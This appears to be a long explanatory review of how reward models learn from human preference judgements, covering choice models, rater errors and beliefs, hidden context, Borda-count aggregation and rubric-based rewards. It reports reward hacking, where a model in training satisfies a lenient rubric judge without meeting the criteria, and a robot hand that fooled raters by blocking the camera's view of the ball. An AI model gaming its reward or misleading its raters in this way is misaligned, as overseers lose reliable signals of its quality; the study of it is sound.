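| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
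| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

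Showing participants the partial return or regret influenced their judgments, although nobody told them to use the numbers. But the researchers needed the true rewards to calculate those numbers, and developers who had the true rewards wouldn't need raters. The result is therefore only evidence that the way people judge can shift.

Training raters is more practical. Participants learned to calculate the statistic, saw how to use it and practised with feedback. Both groups then followed their target model more closely, but the algorithm learned less well from the group taught partial return. The researchers attribute this to the insecure zero point problem. Those raters gave better answers to the question the algorithm assumed, but that question left out information the algorithm needed.

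When the researchers trained people on the van and then had them judge a spaceship game with different rewards, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret takes more work to calculate and the group trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. That group also had less room to improve. Untrained people in the new game already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return, so teaching people to calculate regret may have added little to what they do by intuition.

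The easiest change to make was to the wording of the question. Control groups answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on their fit to regret. In the last experiment, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The tunnels made it possible to distinguish regret from a third statistic, the *change in expected return*, which adds the points won to the improvement in the van's position and so counts good luck in the van's favour. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would lead people to judge by this third statistic. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

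Each group had only nine or ten people. The tests compare individual judgements, and each person supplied dozens, so the p-values are better evidence about these particular people than about raters in general. The researchers also judged from graphs whether learning improved, without a statistical test. Still, the tunnel experiment is a useful warning that developers can't tell from the wording alone which question raters will answer.

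### Single replies and whole conversations

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* includes an important caveat. Most training of language models from human feedback treats a reply as a single step, and there the difference between the two choice models largely disappears. Both ibuprofen answers start from the same request. If nothing follows them, V(end) is zero and the regret of each is V(start) minus its own reward, so

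regret(B) − regret(A) = r(A) − r(B)

The lead of answer A is the same under either model, and a developer gets the same result by assuming the wrong one.

In a conversation, a reply can affect the ones that follow. Answer B asks the user which tablets she takes, and most of the benefit comes in the next reply, when the chatbot can use what she says. A rater who counts only a reply's immediate benefit will see little value in the question, but a rater who judges the reply as a decision will see more.

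Knox and colleagues point out that ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's 2022 assistant all held conversations, although developers trained them as if each reply ended the conversation. If the learned score is a reward, the developers were in effect assuming that later rewards count for nothing. If it is an advantage, they didn't need that assumption, because the score for answer B already includes the benefit of asking. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but the second justification holds only if raters consider how the conversation will continue. If they reward immediate content instead, a model trained one reply at a time will learn to guess which tablets the user takes rather than ask.

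The scores' unreliable zero point could also cause trouble if developers trained a model to maximise its total score over a conversation. Adding the same positive amount to every reply's score changes no comparison between two replies, but it raises the total more for longer conversations. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that, as far as its authors know, few developers have built comparisons of whole conversations into training. It predicts that its methods will be most useful for models that carry out longer tasks.

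### Values and mistakes

The partial return and regret models differ in what they represent raters as caring about, but both treat departures from it as random noise. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that this is too simple, because feedback depends on the person, the setting and what the person has learned so far. (The Boltzmann distribution is the general form of the Bradley–Terry formula.) Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an algorithm needs more than people's choices to learn both their values and their systematic mistakes.

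Suppose a rater always picks answer A. Here are two explanations:

- She values A at 1 and B at 0, and picks whichever she values more.
- She values A at −1 and B at 0, and picks whichever she values less.

Both explanations predict the same choice every time, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns values into behaviour a *planner*. They show that for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the behaviour while ignoring the values. This adds a third explanation, in which the rater values nothing and picks A anyway.

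Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the second explanation, which seems perverse, can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. One of the simplest explanations is that people always do exactly what they want and never make a mistake.

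A believable account of a person is longer because it has to include their biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to specify the strength of the effect for each product and person. This part of the argument is informal, and the proofs assume a programming language that can briefly express steps such as reversing a sign.

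How developers should train the model depends on why a rater preferred a confident wrong answer. If she values confidence above accuracy, training the model to sound confident gives her what she wants. If she missed the mistake, the same training makes the model worse by her own standards.

Despite Armstrong and Mindermann's result, data can help developers choose between two particular choice models, as they did with partial return and regret. But developers can't use data alone to choose among all possible planners, so they have to add what the paper calls *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model contains one, since it assumes that people choose the answer they value more at least half the time. This rules out the perverse explanation, but it also treats every consistent mistake as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann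 consider that assumption too strong and simplicity too weak, and hope to find something in between.

They add that people interpret one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Developers might assume that nobody wants advice that would injure them, or that raters' choices reflect their values better after they have checked the facts. Asking raters to explain their choices helps only if developers can also assume that raters know their reasons and report them honestly. Some people have confidently defended chatbot answers they had originally rejected.

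### What did the rater think the AI had done?

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose one way to separate raters' values from their mistakes. In an early experiment they describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but looked as if it was holding the ball, and people approved. The algorithm attributed their approval to what the hand had actually done. With information about what they believed, it could have attributed the approval to grasping instead.

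Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether code is valid or has a security flaw, and that each feature has a fixed value to the person. The true worth of some behaviour and the score it receives are then

true worth = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value)

score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value)

The algorithm infers the values from the scores and the beliefs, then applies those values to what really happened. The numbers below are invented, but the situation follows one of Lang and Forré's examples. Both programs are valid and have a security flaw, which the rater notices only in the second.

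| Program | What is really there | What the rater believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Valid, with a flaw | Valid | 2 |
| Second | Valid, with a flaw | Valid, with a flaw | −3 |

The first score shows that valid code is worth 2 to the rater. The second shows that a flaw is worth −3 − 2 = −5. The first program is therefore really worth −3, although the rater gave it 2. An ordinary algorithm would have rewarded the model for writing it.

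Without the second program, the algorithm couldn't have determined this. The rater would never have knowingly judged a flaw, so a value of +1 for flaws would fit her score as well as −5 does, and a model trained with the wrong value might learn to add flaws. This ambiguity remains whenever different sets of values fit every score equally well but imply a different true worth for something the AI might do. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed she saw. Raters can therefore be wrong about many examples, as long as the algorithm accounts correctly for what they believed and the examples cover all the features that matter.

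Prior knowledge can make up for some missing feedback. In another example, a child, Alice, scores stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitable stories are enough for the algorithm to work out how much she values each feature. If the algorithm already knows that a child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary stories, it needs only three.

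The hard part is finding out what raters believe. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use, let alone a record of their beliefs about each example. They prove that a substitute for the true account of these beliefs will also work if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true account allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating these into concepts that people understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical, with no test on real raters. Its main results also assume people can give exact scores, although an appendix deals with choices between two options.

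An account of the rater's beliefs is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say developers need, but a wrong account can mislead the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses the correct value of 2 for valid code but wrongly assumes that the rater noticed the flaw in the first program. It will infer that she doesn't mind flaws at all. Developers could reduce this risk by asking raters what they think each answer contains as well as which they prefer. For example, a rater who picks ibuprofen answer A could also say whether she thinks it is safe for someone taking blood-pressure tablets.

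That would help with raters who had never heard of the interaction, but not with one who knew about it and took "more helpful" to mean "more pleasant to receive", because she has no mistaken belief about it to correct. The algorithm will correctly infer that she highly values a friendly tone, but the developers still won't know how much she cares about safety.

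## What does a model learn when raters pursue different objectives?

Suppose some raters choose the more pleasant of two answers and others choose the safer one, and both groups know the facts and judge carefully. Training still combines all their choices into a single score for each answer. Which group's preference the model learns can depend on details that seem purely technical, such as which other answers the developers included in the comparisons.

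### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give hidden context a simple mathematical form. They write u(a, z) for the value of answer a in context z. The context could be who the rater is, which criterion they are applying, what day it is, or whatever makes one person contradict themselves. In each context the rater picks the answer with the higher value, so over many judgements

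P(A over B) = share of contexts in which u(A, z) > u(B, z)

with ties counting as half. The reward model has to predict these choices with a score that leaves z out, so it must combine the contexts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how.

### Ranking answers by their average wins

Bradley–Terry training provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it wins comparisons, averaged over its rivals.

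In a hypothetical example, a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer A covers every method, including burning the nest. Answer B covers the main methods and explains what to wear and when to call a professional. Answer C only recommends a spray and tells the user to follow the label. The instructions ask raters which answer is "better". Sixty per cent of raters take this to mean "more complete" and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 per cent take it to mean "safer" and rank them B, C, A.

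| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

If the developers compare only A and B, A ranks first. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B ranks first, although most raters prefer A to B. Including C changes the result because all the raters prefer B to C, but those who care about safety prefer C to A.

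The proof is short. Training adjusts each score until no further change improves the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum over rivals c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = sum over rivals c of P(a over c)

A higher score raises an answer's predicted win rate against every rival, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. (Counting each answer as tied with itself gives them all the same set of rivals and doesn't change the ranking.)

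For the wasp answers, the best fit puts B 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C.

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Choices the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's predicted wins add up to 1.2, as they should, but the reward model wrongly predicts that B beats A. No single scale can reproduce all three splits, because A leads B and C by the same margin, which would require B and C to have the same score.

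The theorem assumes that developers have enough comparisons to know every win rate exactly, that they compare all pairs equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. InstructGPT's raters nearly met the second condition, since ranking a set of answers compares every pair once. Anthropic's workers saw only two replies at a time, so other answers could affect the result only through how the reward model generalised. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments, in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

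The Borda count can be a sensible way to settle a disagreement. Every rater puts B first or second, while 40 per cent put A last, so a committee might well choose B as a compromise. Critics complain that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda order matches the order of average value if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. But switching between completeness and safety doesn't act like such noise, because it helps some answers and hurts others.

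### Technical choices that change the winner

The developers might not compare all pairs equally often. Suppose they draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool that the model has written. B then beats A overall only if answers like C make up more than a fifth of the pool, so a model that happens to write many versions of C would help B even if no rater had changed their mind. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies this sensitivity to near-duplicates and describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as close.

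Developers often reduce several raters' votes to the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by a majority. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now comes first, reversing the earlier result.

Other methods avoid reducing the votes to one scale. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to write answers that people would prefer to those of any rival model. Without a penalty for changing the model, this method always gives A, because A wins a majority against both B and C. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give each of the three some of the time. Another method, proposed in 2025, fits several reward models whose combined votes match the raters' actual splits.

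| What the developers do | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare only A and B | A first |
| Compare all three pairs equally often | B first |
| Keep only the majority's choice for each pair | A first |
| Use Nash learning without a penalty | Always A |
| Fit a reward model to each group and sample by group size | A 60% of the time, B 40% |

Reinforcement learning makes these differences larger. Suppose the starting model gives each candidate answer equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for changing the model, is 0.1. With scores from A and B alone, the trained model gives A 98 per cent of the time, but with scores from all three pairs, it gives B 95 per cent of the time.

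Raters can also exploit the rule. If more than a third of the people who want completeness pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count. A paid rater would seldom know enough about the other votes to try it, but an organised group of users might.

Real reward models can't score every answer independently, so they can also rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. Suppose a reward model can measure only length. Every rater prefers a 52-word answer to a 50-word one because the extra two words are useful, but 70 per cent prefer both to a rambling answer of 500 words. The best fit gives shorter answers higher scores, so the model ranks the 50-word answer above the 52-word one. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such failures can occur with linear reward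 models and with some richer ones. There may be a technical fix, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the comparisons can make the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences.

### A mild majority and a badly affected minority

Training can favor the answer that does less good, even with only two answers and a perfect record of the votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so their votes teach the chatbot to leave the grants out. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

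Suppose that 80 per cent of users are well off and lose 1 point each from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. The average user gains

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

but the votes go 80 to 20 against the information, and its score ends up 1.39 below the alternative's. The Borda count isn't to blame here, because with two options it is the same as majority rule. The votes simply don't record how much each person cares.

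Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value people place on an option from their choices between pairs of options. In their proof, everybody values option A at 0. In one population, half the people value option B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Half of each population prefers B to A, so the comparison data are identical, but B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second.

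Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, though raters might exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe less direct sources of information, such as how long a rater takes to choose. They also report that two comparisons from each rater can, under some assumptions, reveal how many people hold each pattern of preferences, while one comparison from each cannot. Developers who want to use this must record which choices came from the same person.

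### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning to detect hidden context, meaning unrecorded factors that affect how people judge an answer. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

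The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which people judged helpfulness and harm separately. They trained reward models from Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on each kind of judgement and on the two combined. They then had the models score pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a chatbot's safety training. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

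| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

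Learning a spread of scores helped only in the "cautious" versions, which rank answers by the 1st percentile of their possible scores. For example, a harmful reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a cautious score of 1 − 2.33 = −1.33. A safe reply with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores about −0.33, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

The researchers also used the spread to measure hidden context across a whole dataset. In the mean-and-variance version, the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness data, 77 per cent with only the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent with the two combined.

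However, the researchers had to alter Anthropic's data to hide the context more thoroughly. The harmlessness conversations mostly contained harmful requests and the helpfulness ones mostly didn't, so a reward model could use the request to predict which standard applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows what happens in an extreme case, when the request gives no clue to the rater's objective. The researchers also tested only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

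A cautious reward model would still steer the chatbot away from mentioning the Pell Grant. The information helps a few people greatly and mildly annoys everyone else, so its value varies widely, and its worst outcomes are worse than those of leaving it out.

### Why raters diverge

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of real disagreements in two datasets where several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which people had only slight preferences.

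The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. A pair could have more than one, and the table leaves out the two rarest.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request from the user | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
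| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or faulty text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences instead of rater error. Their figures suggest that error is a minor cause, but don't show that the other disagreements come from differences in values. A rater might prefer the longer answer because they generally like detail or because they took "helpful" to mean thorough. The researchers inferred why raters disagreed by reading the answers, without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6 for both datasets).

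The category for ambiguous requests covers cases where raters could disagree about what the user wanted even if they understood their own instructions perfectly. In one, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described the server, and the other imitated its command line.

Standard reward models' scores mostly failed to reflect these disagreements. In one test on HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average scores scored the better answer 1.57 points higher when raters agreed. When they disagreed, it still scored one answer 1.22 points higher, and 1.34 points higher when people on both sides felt strongly. So a language model trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer everybody likes.

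Zhang and colleagues then improved on the 2023 method. Their version also predicts a mean and a variance, but it learns from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences, and it allows for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. Another version predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5. The last column in the table below shows how often a model would pick out the contested pair when shown it alongside a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.50.

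| Reward model | Dataset | Matched raters' choices | Spotted the contested pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 66.3% | 0.46 |
| 2023 mean and variance | MultiPref | 53.3% | 0.55 |
| New mean and variance | MultiPref | 66.4% | 0.62 |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| 2023 mean and variance | HelpSteer2 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| New mean and variance | HelpSteer2 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
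| Predicts scores from 1 to 5 | HelpSteer2 | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The new models no longer lose accuracy when they learn about disagreement, but they are still poor at detecting it. A developer who used the best of them to select contested pairs for human review would miss many and include many uncontested ones.

AI judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73.8 per cent of the pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. AI judges also consistently favoured answers that covered several interpretations of an ambiguous request, scoring them 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for answers that asked the user what they meant. A judge with this preference might mark down the longer ibuprofen answer for asking which tablets the user takes.

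### What seven preference datasets reward

Developers often combine datasets from projects that asked different people different questions. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find what each dataset rewards without guessing beforehand. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder first found up to 32 recurring differences between paired answers in each of seven datasets. A language model then described each difference in words, and a statistical model estimated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

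| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
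| PRISM | Asserts firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

These features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also partly matched the reasons people gave. In a sample of 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment, 60 per cent of the written explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features chosen at random from those absent.

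LMArena's voters penalised refusals, while Anthropic's workers penalised compliance with harmful requests. If a developer pools the two datasets without recording where each judgement came from, the source becomes hidden context. The requests may provide clues, as they did in Anthropic's own data, but if people make the same harmful request on both platforms, their judgements could teach the model opposite lessons.

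The answers raters choose from also limit what they can teach a model. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from many different models and differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so its answers differed more in content. If both answers to a request are equally secular, a rater's choice can't show whether they would have preferred a religious one, however clear the instructions are.

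Movva and colleagues warn that their features predict annotators' choices but may not cause them. For example, the large penalty for sustainability could mean that annotators oppose environmental advice, or that the advice was irrelevant to those conversations. A developer would need to know which explanation is correct before acting on the figure.

### Values, readings and errors

Three raters choose the same short, friendly answer about ibuprofen for different reasons. The first doesn't know the risk, and the second finds the answer nicer to receive. The third knows the risk and understands that the developers care about safety, but believes that adults should get brief answers and look after themselves. The developers would need to respond differently to each rater, but the clicks they see are identical.

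| Reason for the choice | Suitable response | Risk of misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Supply the facts, or ask someone with the expertise | Personalising would give uninformed users more unsafe advice |
| Different reading | Rewrite the question | Treating it as a value would preserve an accident of wording |
| Different values | Personalise, or choose a fair way to decide | "Correcting" it would impose the developers' view |

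Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest starting with the type of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise that developers should remove. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's beliefs and experience, so developers should expect and record disagreement. Tasks such as labelling pictures fall in between, because guidelines help but some pictures remain ambiguous.

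They also warn against defining terms just to get everybody to agree. In one study they describe, researchers wanted consistent labels for violence on television, and their categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos* with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama full of fights. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have accepted them.

The type of task won't tell developers why raters disagree about ibuprofen, because that one comparison involves a medical fact, an unclear word and a view about responsibility. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot in which developers investigate each disagreement before collecting the full set of labels. Developers could give the pilot raters the facts about ibuprofen and see who changes their answer, then ask the narrower question about safety. Raters who still disagree are more likely to hold different values. This test isn't conclusive,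 since the third rater may switch to the safer answer just because the developers have asked for it.

Movva and colleagues show how easily correcting raters' mistakes can be confused with overriding their values. They relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals. A reward model trained on the relabelled data scored 37 per cent higher for safety on a standard benchmark, with no loss of overall performance. But many of those voters may have meant what they chose, and relabelling their votes overrules them. That is defensible if the developers want raters to extend the developers' own policy, as in Coyne's first role, but not if they claim to be following public opinion.

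When people's values differ, developers can tailor rewards to individual users instead of applying one set of values to everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn a few basic reward functions from many people, then estimate each user's mixture of them from a handful of choices. Similarly, Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each annotator in Community Alignment to improve predictions of that person's later choices. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a reward model with 20 specialised parts, one of which handles requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems. The model selects its parts mainly by the topic of the request, so it may distinguish kinds of question better than kinds of people.

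Sampling from several reward models also preserves disagreement, and it could make creative writing more varied. It works less well in the wasps' nest example, because 60 per cent of users would get the answer that includes burning the nest, whether or not they cared about safety.

Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A system that learns from clicks will learn a user's mistakes along with their values. Movva and colleagues' method lets developers limit personalisation to chosen features, such as whether a user gets paragraphs or bullet points. For the ibuprofen question, developers could let a user's clicks determine how brief and friendly the answer is, but not whether it includes the warning about blood-pressure tablets.

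## Would stating the objective clearly solve the problem?

Many of the problems described so far began with a vague question like "Which answer is more helpful?" Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by writing longer guidelines, asking about each quality separately, scoring answers against a list of criteria, or having a model judge answers using written principles. But a person or model still has to interpret what the developers wrote.

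### Guidelines with worked cases

Detailed guidelines removed most of the raters' disagreement in the experiment on hateful tweets. Worked cases probably matter here, because a definition of "unsafe medical advice" isn't enough for a rater to choose between the answers in the ibuprofen pair. With a worked case, raters can learn that if a painkiller may interact with medicine the user has mentioned, they should prefer the answer that warns of this, even if it is less friendly.

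Developers can't foresee every case their written instructions need to cover. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to find the missing cases for software that classifies conversations. Several models apply the same written definitions to real conversations. Where the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the text and drafts a correction for a person to review. Each round puts in writing a decision that somebody would otherwise have made without recording it.

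This method finds only the passages that models interpret differently, so it misses any sentence that every model misreads in the same way. The text also grows to hundreds of lines, and any correction may contradict an earlier one, so the developers also use AI to check it for consistency. Human raters, who often skip instructions, may not finish a document that long.

### One quality at a time

Developers can also ask raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately instead of giving an overall verdict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which people ranked answers twice. They chose the more helpful answer based only on quality, clarity and relevance, and separately chose the safer one using 19 categories of harm. A rater could call answer A more helpful and answer B safer without guessing which one mattered more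 to the developers.

Training still needs a single reward, so the developers have to weigh the two results. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters find A more helpful, which puts it 0.85 ahead, and 80 per cent find B safer, which puts it 1.39 ahead. If w is the weight on helpfulness, A wins when

w × 0.85 > (1 − w) × 1.39

which means when w is above 0.62. With a single vague question, every rater would have set this weight privately. With two questions, the developers set it themselves and can publish it. The price is twice as many questions, and the halo effect may keep the answers from being fully independent.

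### Rubrics

A rubric goes further, with its own list of criteria for each request. A judge, which is nowadays usually a model, marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = sum of (w × c) / sum of w

Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question. It uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

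| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure medicines | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks which tablets the user takes | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests talking to a pharmacist | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a friendly tone | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Gunjal and colleagues also compared models trained using a vague criterion with models trained using specific ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 medical requests. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers and gave each an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers varied what the judge received along with the answer. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 other requests from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations for which physicians had written scoring criteria.

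| What the judge received during training | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the request | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer without written criteria improved the result by nearly 8 points, so some of the benefit of the best rubrics came from the medical knowledge in the reference answers. But rubrics written without a reference answer also improved it by about 8 points. In a similar set of runs, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, and the trained model scored 32.7 per cent. The judge had no outside source of medical knowledge in those runs, so the gain seems to come from spelling out what each request requires before scoring answers.

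The researchers also tried one fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", for every request. It did worse than rubrics written for individual requests. A developer who replaces "helpful" with "accurate, complete and concise" is probably still being too general.

The HealthBench scores overstate the benefit of rubrics, because HealthBench itself uses rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that provides a more independent check, training with rubrics improved on training with scores given without criteria by up to 7 per cent in relative terms, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench. All the judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show how much human raters would gain from the same rubrics.

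Rubrics take work to write. Physicians produced about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Applying them can be cheap on a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 to judge 50 training steps, with an average of seven criteria per request. More criteria require more calls to the judge, but developers may not need to check every criterion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a method that selected the most informative half of the criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary training with the full list.

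### The judge still has to read the criterion

A model in training can learn to satisfy a lenient judge instead of meeting the criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained versions of the same small model with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three leading models all rejected.

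| Judge used in training | Medical requests | Science requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Most of the apparent progress on medical requests late in training with the weaker judge was not real. That model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also used in Gunjal's experiment, so a stronger judge might have produced better models there.

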